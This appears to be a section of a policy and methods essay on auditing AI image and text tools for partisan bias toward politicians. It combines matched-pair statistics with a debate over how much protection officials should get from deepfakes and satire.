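Abboud and colleagues set a good example in how they checked their AI grader. They had it score each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results. They also used a second AI grader, hid the country names in some pairs and had two people score 50 pairs. The second grader gave each model a bias score 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on a 15-point scale, but ranked the models in nearly the same order. A tester should therefore trust comparisons made by one grader more than its absolute scores.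 When testing depictions of politicians, the tester can also give the grader the same poem twice with only the name changed. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the grader.

### A worked example with 400 pairs

Suppose a tester sends 400 matched pairs of requests, one about a politician from side A and one about a politician from side B.

| | B's request passes | The model refuses B's request |
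|---|---|---|
| A's request passes | 300 | 12 |
| The model refuses A's request | 28 | 60 |

The model refused 88 requests about side A, or 22%, and 72 about side B, or 18%. The gap is four percentage points.

McNemar's test, the standard test for matched yes-or-no results, ignores the 360 pairs in which both requests had the same outcome. If the model treated the sides alike, the other 40 pairs should split about evenly, and they split 28 to 12. The test squares the difference and divides it by the total:

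(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 256 / 40 = 6.4

The p-value is about 0.011, so an even-handed model would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.1% of the time. The standard error of the gap is √(40 − 16²/400) / 400, or about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 7.1 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be trivial or fairly large.

The matching makes a big difference. If the tester had treated the same results as 800 unrelated requests, the p-value would have been about 0.16, and the gap would have looked like chance.

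*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios and advised against the "exact" version because it misses too many real differences. It recommended the mid-p version, which never produced more false alarms than it should have. On these numbers the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.017 and the mid-p test about 0.0115, so the choice hardly matters here. OpenAI uses the exact test to compare its image models on the same prompts, and could also use it to compare politicians.

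OpenAI does not adjust its p-values for the number of comparisons it makes. A tester who examines six companies should adjust them, because more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of medical answers, uses Holm's method. With six comparisons, that method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, so the result of 0.011 would no longer count as significant.

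The number of pairs needed depends on the gap g and on the share d of pairs with different outcomes. A version of the usual formula appears in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi:

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

This gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If 10% of pairs have different outcomes, as in the example, a four-point gap needs about 490 pairs and a two-point gap about 1,960. The tester with 400 pairs had only about a 72% chance of detecting a true four-point gap.

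Failing to find a gap does not show that there is none. If the 40 pairs had split 20 to 20, the 95% interval would still have run from about −3.1 to 3.1 points. A company that wants to prove it is even-handed needs to test whether the gap is small enough to be negligible, using a limit chosen in advance. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* used a limit of 1.5 points. With a limit of two points, a company would need about 2,140 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that its gap was below the limit, assuming the true gap was zero.

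### Counting politicians instead of prompts

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not if many involve the same people. If the 400 pairs consist of 20 pairs of politicians with 20 prompts each, one senator whose name triggers a filter could account for the whole gap.

*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* gives Durkalski and colleagues' version of McNemar's test, which deals with this. For each pair of politicians, the tester subtracts the share of prompts refused only for B from the share refused only for A. The statistic is the square of the sum of these differences, divided by the sum of their squares. If the 16 extra refusals all involve one pair and the other 19 pairs balance out, the statistic is 1 and the p-value is about 0.32. If 16 pairs have one extra refusal each, the statistic is 16 and the p-value is below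 0.001. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the second is good evidence of bias against a party.

Clustering also increases the number of request pairs a test needs by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per pair of politicians and ρ measures how similar the results for the same pair of politicians are. With 20 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 400 pairs of requests provide only as much information as about 138 independent ones. The interval for the four-point gap would widen to between about −1.2 and 9.2 points. Adding politicians helps more than adding prompts. With 100 pairs of politicians and four prompts each, the tester would still have 400 pairs of requests, but the factor would be only 1.3.

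The factor can be much larger in practice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI programming tools, repeated each task 13 times and found factors from 2.4 to 12.4. Its original plan had treated the pairs as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that some published language model results probably have overly narrow intervals because of the same assumption.

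Resampling is another solution. The tester draws 20 pairs of politicians at random from the 20 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap using all the prompts for the pairs drawn. After the tester repeats this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups in this way. Scenes need resampling too, because one badly chosen scene affects the results for every politician. Abboud and colleagues resampled their scenarios and then, as a check, their pairs of countries.

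### Separating office, party and person

In a country with one head of government, any comparison of that person with the main challenger mixes the effect of office with the effect of party. Lower offices solve this problem because both parties hold some of them. A tester can use a two-by-two design to compare refusal rates for officials and challengers from each party.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
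| Sitting officials | 26% | 22% |
| Challengers | 18% | 14% |

In the full table, office accounts for eight points of the 12-point gap between party A's officials and party B's challengers, and party accounts for four. Someone who compared only those two groups might attribute the whole gap to party.

The gap between parties might also exist only among officials, for example if a company protects whichever party is in power. Statisticians call this an interaction. Detecting one takes about four times as many pairs as detecting an equally large average gap between parties, so a small test will usually miss it. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) develops the statistics for audits that vary several traits at once, and applies them to racial discrimination in access to justice.

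Matching cannot remove every difference between real officials and challengers. Invented politicians allow a cleaner test because the tester can give the same fictional person either party and either office. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) randomly rotates names in its tests of housing recommendations so that no single name determines the result. Invented politicians work well for testing poems but less well for images, because the model has no face to imitate. A model might also be fair to fictional Republicans but not to real ones.

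A change of government provides a better test with real people. Suppose a model refuses 24% of requests about a prime minister from party A and 18% about the challenger from party B. After the challenger wins, it refuses 20% of requests about the former prime minister and 22% about the new one. The gap has moved eight points, from six against A to two against B. Half of that change, four points, is the effect of office. The average of the two gaps, two points against A, is the combined effect of party and person. Separating party from person requires results from many seats, because individual quirks tend to average out across them.

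Most winners of the November 2026 midterms take office in January 2027, so a tester could collect the first set of results in December. The campaign will be over by then, so special treatment of candidates should not affect the comparison much. The tester should also include politicians whose status does not change, in case a company alters its filters in the meantime. A model may lack information about who has taken office, so some prompts should state the person's current title.

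### Adding private people

The test should include private people as a third group, to show whether a filter protects politicians in particular. Research doesn't justify making humiliating fakes of private people without their consent, so the tester should recruit volunteers who agree to the specific scenes and to how the tester will store the results.

The tester has to upload photographs of the volunteers, and in this part of the test should also upload photographs of the politicians, so that the same rules on edits apply to both. The tester can then ask for the same edit to a photograph of a senator and one of a volunteer, such as closing the person's eyes and moving them to a public meeting. For poems, the private person can be an invented teacher at an invented school.

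A company may have good reasons to treat politicians and private people differently, so a tester should not interpret a gap between these groups the same way as a gap between parties. The tester should compare it with the company's written policy. If OpenAI forbids edits of any real person without consent but its tool allows more such edits for volunteers than for senators, the tool is not enforcing the rule consistently.

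### Unequal facts and more than two parties

Two politicians can have the same office, age and fame but very different records. If one has a fraud conviction, a model might reasonably write a harsher poem about that politician's honesty. Changing the name in the prompt therefore also changes the relevant facts. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) discusses a similar objection to studies of discrimination, that a researcher cannot change race or gender while keeping everything else the same.

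The tester can reduce the effect of differences between the politicians' records by using two sets of scenes. One set would contain embarrassing events that happened to neither politician, though these can be hard to find. For example, real footage has shown Trump with his eyes closed at an event, so a scene of a politician sleeping is not equally fictional for him. The other set would describe real misconduct that people from both parties consider equally serious. If a model adds excuses for only one side's misconduct in this set, the difference in the records does not explain it.

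For text, the tester can also supply the facts. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) varies a person's group and the relevant facts independently, so the tester can see whether the group still matters when the facts are the same. A tester could do the same with fictional politicians by giving half the members of each party a fraud conviction. Models still bring outside associations to such prompts, and Abboud and colleagues caution that their fictional countries cannot fully separate bias from a model's plausibility judgments.

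Most democracies have more than two significant parties. Six parties make 15 possible pairs, and testing each pair separately makes false positives more likely. The tester can start with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more matched groups, and compare individual pairs only if the overall test finds a difference. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) uses Switzerland, whose six major parties allow a finer measure of political leaning than a two-party system does. A test there could reveal a model that is fair to the large centrist parties but harsh to the parties at either end.

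For comparisons between countries, government and opposition may be more useful categories than left and right. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) groups about 200 politicians from 23 countries this way, though it tests models' political stances rather than how they depict people. The tester should include the developer's home country, because Noels and colleagues found that some models refused far more often when the political figure was from there.

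### Equal rules with unequal effects

A model can treat both sides of every matched pair alike and still affect one party more. Most of the AI ads in the 2026 midterms came from Republican-affiliated groups. Image tools that refused every realistic attack on any candidate would therefore have stopped mostly Republican ads, but a matched-pair test would have found no gap because the same rule applied to Democrats.

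To measure how a rule affects each party, researchers need a representative sample of users' requests, which usually only the company has. Suppose supporters of one party make 900 requests for realistic fakes, supporters of the other make 100, and the model refuses half of each. It then refuses 450 requests from the first group and 50 from the second. This difference gives the company a reason to check that the rule prevents enough deception to justify the burden. It does not prove that the company is biased, because the company could equalise the numbers only by applying different rules to the two parties.

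Matching politicians by fame across parties can hide an unequal effect. A party that has been in power for years will probably have more famous members, and image models draw famous people better. Its politicians may therefore appear in more convincing fakes than their opponents do, even if the filters are identical. A matched test removes this difference. The tester should publish results for a random sample of each party's politicians alongside the matched results, since the random sample includes the differences that users and politicians actually experience.

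## Whether sitting officials should get less protection, the same or more

A model can treat politicians from every party alike and still protect all of them too much or too little. Some people think officials should have less protection from AI depictions than private people. Others want the same rule for everyone, and still others want extra protection for officials and candidates, at least near elections.

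### Less protection

In August 2025 Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote an op-ed about a deepfake of herself. Someone had altered video of her at a hearing so that she seemed to complain, in crude language, that Republicans had better-looking women in their advertisements. The joke referred to a jeans advertisement with the actress Sydney Sweeney. According to Mediaite's *Senate Democrat Addresses Deepfake Video of Her Talking About ‘Ugly’ Democrats*, TikTok removed the video, Meta labelled it as AI, and X told her to try for a Community Note, a correction written by users. Klobuchar concluded that Congress should pass NO FAKES, the likeness bill she co-sponsors.

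The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the video was satire, which the First Amendment protects, and that politicians should get "thicker skin". Its best argument is that officials are biased judges of what is false, and it gives examples from both parties. Florida's health department threatened television stations over advertisements supporting abortion rights, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's deepfake law after a parody of Kamala Harris upset him. Techdirt's *Amy Klobuchar Wants To Break The Internet* criticises Klobuchar's choice of example. Satirists have little reason to trust the bill's exception for satire if a senator cites a satirical video to show why the bill is needed.

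Officials can also answer back. Klobuchar could publish an op-ed that news sites covered, which a schoolteacher could not expect. But Gizmodo pointed out that many more people would now learn that the fake existed because of her reply.

Klobuchar gave two reasons for taking the video seriously. Some viewers "clearly thought it was real", and others might think less of her even if they knew it was fake. The second reason would also apply to most satire, because satirists usually want their audience to think less of the target. The first is harder to dismiss, because even if Klobuchar ignored the video, some viewers would still believe she said it. Cato replies that laws against fraud and election interference still apply to AI, but a made-up remark about jeans is probably neither.

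Sexual fakes are a stronger reason not to lower officials' protection across the board. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men who appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it. After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and other factors, women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected. Anyone can make such an image from an official portrait, so taking office is enough to put a woman at risk.

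If officials had less protection against these images too, nearly all the harm would fall on women, and some women might decide not to run for office. Free-speech advocates can accept a ban without giving up much, but a ban alone may not achieve much. Shultz found that exposure was no lower in countries with deepfake laws, and blames weak enforcement.

### The same protection for everyone

Performers' unions and supporters of likeness laws argue that people's faces and voices belong to them, whatever their job. According to MPR News (2025), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said during the dispute over OpenAI's Sora that the danger should concern "all Americans, all of us". The actor Bryan Cranston, quoted by Tom's Guide, called managing AI replicas of oneself a "personal and professional right". On this view, a senator keeps that right after winning an election.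 The Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar lists SAG-AFTRA, the big record companies, OpenAI and YouTube among the supporters of the NO FAKES bill.

If the same rule covers officials and private people, a company doesn't have to sort people by status. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* gives this as a reason for OpenAI's opt-out.

Yet even some people who want control over likenesses make an exception for officials. Bernice King, who objected to Sora videos of her father, Martin Luther King, argued that he "was not an elected official" and that his image was not public domain, according to The Source's *OpenAI Pulls Plug On MLK Jr. Deepfakes After Request From King Family*. OpenAI did not adopt her distinction, and its joint statement with the King estate, taken literally, covers a prime minister too. The statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), acknowledged free-speech interests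 in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should "ultimately have control" over their likenesses.

An equal right could therefore let people with lawyers block depictions of themselves. The NO FAKES bill exempts parody, but Daphne Keller of Stanford, quoted in Techdirt, calls its list of exceptions "long, hard-to-parse" and warns that the high damages would threaten journalists and parodists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation adds that proving parody in court can be very expensive. Because of these risks, a satirist might delete a video even if they would probably win the case.

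YouTube answers this objection by letting people request removal without guaranteeing it. In March 2026 it offered its likeness-detection tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists. The tool finds AI-generated videos of a participant's face, and the participant can ask YouTube to take them down. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says YouTube will preserve parody and satire, even of world leaders. This is a reasonable compromise if YouTube applies the exception well, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. TechYes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* reports that YouTube would not say who was in the pilot group, or whether President Trump was.

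Equal rules can also favour officials if the person depicted has to object. In July 2026 Meta introduced an image tool that let users put any adult in a picture by tagging their public Instagram account. Account holders had to opt out to prevent this, and Meta did not notify them when someone used their likeness. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy, while Meta said the tool had built-in protections. Officials have staff who can find the opt-out setting, so requiring consent for realistic pictures would treat officials and private people such as teachers more equally.

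### More protection, at least near elections

Someone impersonating an official can mislead far more people than someone impersonating a teacher, and can also use the authority of the office. The Hill's *Klobuchar weighs in on deepfake video of her talking about Sydney Sweeney* mentions that someone used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contact high-level government officials. The impostor used Rubio's voice because people act on what a secretary of state tells them, and not in order to mock Rubio. This is probably the best argument for extra protection, and it applies all year. YouTube's Leslie Miller gave a similar reason for offering its deepfake detection tool to officials, saying in Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) that the risks of impersonation are "particularly high for those in the civic space".

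Election-integrity groups want to protect voters. Harper, who proposed a list of officials and candidates whom generators should not depict deceptively, also wanted companies to enforce their election rules all year and withhold tools that clone real people's voices. In 2023, Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed banning materially deceptive deepfakes about federal candidates, with exceptions for parody and satire. Klobuchar also supports an equal likeness right for everyone, which is compatible with the ban because the right protects the person depicted, while the ban protects voters.

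Such bans can easily become too broad. According to Fortune (2023), Klobuchar expected the proposed rules to cover an attack ad with a fake picture of Trump hugging the infectious disease expert Anthony Fauci, which voters could mistake for a real event. She thought they would probably also cover a Republican ad that used realistic scenes of boarded-up shops and military patrols to imagine Joe Biden's second term. Voters would know those scenes weren't real because they were set in the future.

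Critics also doubt that the danger is as great as supporters claim. The American Prospect (2026) reports that people prepared for an "AI apocalypse" in 2024 that never came. Mark Warner, the Virginia senator who asked technology companies for stronger safeguards before the midterms, conceded in his letters that attempts to affect the 2024 elections had largely failed. But he added that the tools had improved greatly since then, while federal agencies had cut back their help (Warner, 2026). He is right about the tools, but better tools are evidence of risk rather than harm, so they justify narrow restrictions more than broad ones.

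Most of Warner's requests would not stop anyone from making satire. He asked companies that make AI models to add provenance marks, share their detection methods and help independent media check suspicious files. He also suggested separate reporting tools for public figures, which would give officials faster help against impostors without letting them block jokes.

### Could an official veto satire by opting out?

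The likeness bills cover only realistic replicas, but OpenAI's opt-out, as the company described it, had no exception for cartoons. If a prime minister opts out and the challenger does not, users can generate a cartoon mocking the challenger for falling asleep at a public meeting, but not one mocking the prime minister, who has more power and needs the protection less.

If the sitting official and the challenger both opt out, the company treats them alike, but voters cannot get a cartoon of either. The challenger also loses more by opting out, because a little-known politician needs attention and opting out would block supporters' flattering pictures as well as opponents' jokes.

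No politician seems to have said publicly that they used the opt-out form. Soon after OpenAI introduced it, UTS (2025), an Australian university, observed that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against using it or not to know about it. That October, Columbia Journalism Review reported a test in which ChatGPT drew politicians including JD Vance and Kamala Harris, so presumably they had not opted out either. OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of people who have opted out, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no politician has used the form.

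A company could easily reduce the risk by letting officials and candidates opt out of realistic pictures but not of cartoons or obviously absurd scenes. It could also publish the names of officials who opt out, so that voters could judge them for it. Researchers would need those names too, because an opt-out by one party's leader would otherwise look like bias in the model.

OpenAI might object that it would then have to sort people by status after all, but who holds office is usually public record.

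### Pressure from governments

A leader can get protection without filing a form if a company is worried enough about the leader's government. In 2022 Midjourney blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, then the only world leader on its list, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). David Holz, the company's founder, wrote that he wanted to "minimize drama" and that satire could endanger users in China. He added that access for users in China mattered more than other people's "ability to generate satire". Midjourney seems to have acted preemptively, without an order from Beijing.

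Boucher, who used the tool, pointed out that it would still draw Vladimir Putin as a pot-smoking hippy. Midjourney was in effect giving the most protection to China's leader, whose government punishes satire. Blocking these images only for users in China would have addressed Holz's concern for their safety. Beijing could still have blocked Midjourney over pictures made elsewhere, but restricting everyone for that reason lets one government decide what Midjourney's users everywhere can draw. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that Midjourney also blocked images of both Biden and Trump before the 2024 US election. That was fairer to the two candidates but no better for satirists.

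Chinese developers have less choice. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit output that incites subversion or harms the country's image, and in January 2025 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek declined to explain why people compare Xi to Winnie-the-Pooh. Noels and colleagues found that some developers' models refused more often for political figures from the developer's home country, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one chatbot.

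Indian authorities have mostly pressured the platforms that host pictures, not the companies that generate them. In early 2026, X and Meta told dozens of users that they were withholding posts or accounts because of legal requests from Indian authorities, according to OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026). A video of the comedian Pulkit Mani impersonating Prime Minister Narendra Modi greeting foreign leaders had about 16 million views before Instagram withheld it in India, according to SFLC.in's *Shrinking Digital Space for Humor, Satire, Parody, Sarcasm, and Irony in India*. X withheld an animated cartoon by the news site The Wire that showed Modi receiving an invented medal in Israel. DW describes a blocked drawing of Modi blindfolded beside a dead body.

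None of these could pass as a recording of Modi. Police in Rajasthan even objected to an AI image of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un with a white beard, a kurta and a saffron scarf, according to Alt News. The picture presumably alluded to Modi, who often dresses that way, but it did not show his face, so a filter designed to detect realistic depictions of him would not have covered it.

Platforms in India have little time to consider such differences. Since 20 February 2026, they have had three hours to remove unlawful content or risk losing their legal protection (Bordoloi, 2026, *The 3-Hour Countdown*). In August, the government put further pressure on Meta over AI material (McConvey, 2026, *India warns Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement*). Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier (Surya and Usmani, *Blocked,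 never told why*). That total includes every kind of content, so it does not show how much satire was restricted. The government says most removals concern fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children.

It is also hard to tell who makes the demands. Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026) reported on 30 October that, according to a senior official at India's technology ministry, the ministry was not issuing takedown orders. About a month later, the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy learned that X had restricted his satirical post after a request from the ministry.

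A court order at least comes from a named judge who gives reasons. In August 2026 the Bombay High Court told X, Meta and Google to remove deepfake videos that linked the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, to illicit profits from the government's ethanol fuel policy. The judge made a preliminary finding that the videos were defamatory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026). Removing a realistic fake about corruption is easier to justify than removing a cartoon, as long as the order does not also silence people who ask in their own words who profits from the policy.

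American officials have relied more on letters and hearings. Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned a Google representative about Gemma at a Senate hearing, then sent the letter that led Google to withdraw the model from its developer website. In a second letter, described in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), she complained that the company had still not responded meaningfully.

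Senator Marsha Blackburn's complaint about Gemma's false accusation against her was justified. But Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, had to complain to a data protection authority through a privacy group. Officials can get more protection in practice than the written rules give them. Companies could narrow the gap by publishing the requests they receive from officials and by answering private people's complaints as quickly as officials'.

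### The nine requests under each position

The table applies the three positions to the requests to depict someone asleep at a public meeting. In the middle column, everyone has a right over realistic replicas, as in the likeness bills.

| Request | Less protection for officials | The same for everyone | More protection for officials and candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister, photorealistic | Draw it | Draw it only with consent | Draw a cartoon instead |
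| Challenger, photorealistic | Draw it | Draw it only with consent | Draw a cartoon instead |
| Teacher, photorealistic | Draw it only with consent | Draw it only with consent | Draw it only with consent |
| Prime minister, cartoon | Draw it | Draw it | Draw it |
| Challenger, cartoon | Draw it | Draw it | Draw it |
| Teacher, cartoon | Draw it | Draw it | Draw it |
| Prime minister, poem | Write it | Write it | Write it |
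| Challenger, poem | Write it | Write it | Write it |
| Teacher, poem | Write it | Write it | Write it |

The positions agree on seven of the nine requests. They agree about the teacher's cartoon and poem only if the scene is mild. A company should still refuse requests meant to torment the teacher or to spread a believable accusation.

The first column is the least certain. Cato opposes government restrictions, but someone who shares its view could still accept a company's decision to draw a cartoon instead of a fake press photograph.

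The disagreement over the two politicians' pictures is mainly about photorealism, since it disappears if the user accepts a cartoon. An absurd scene would also remove most of it, because people who worry about deception would have no reason to object. Only a likeness law might still prohibit the picture, unless its satire exception applied.

The second and third positions differ on whether the official's consent is enough. Suppose the prime minister really did fall asleep in the meeting, and the prime minister's campaign asks for a realistic picture of the prime minister wide awake there. A likeness law permits the picture because the person shown has agreed to it. Anyone who wants to protect voters should refuse, because the picture is false evidence about a candidate's fitness for office.

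Other disagreements are about status. Under the first position, the prime minister must tolerate a realistic picture that the teacher could forbid, and only the prime minister's office justifies the difference. Status also matters to the third position when the fake uses the authority of the office. A cloned voice of the prime minister telling people to evacuate a city could cause a panic, but the same message in the teacher's voice probably would not.
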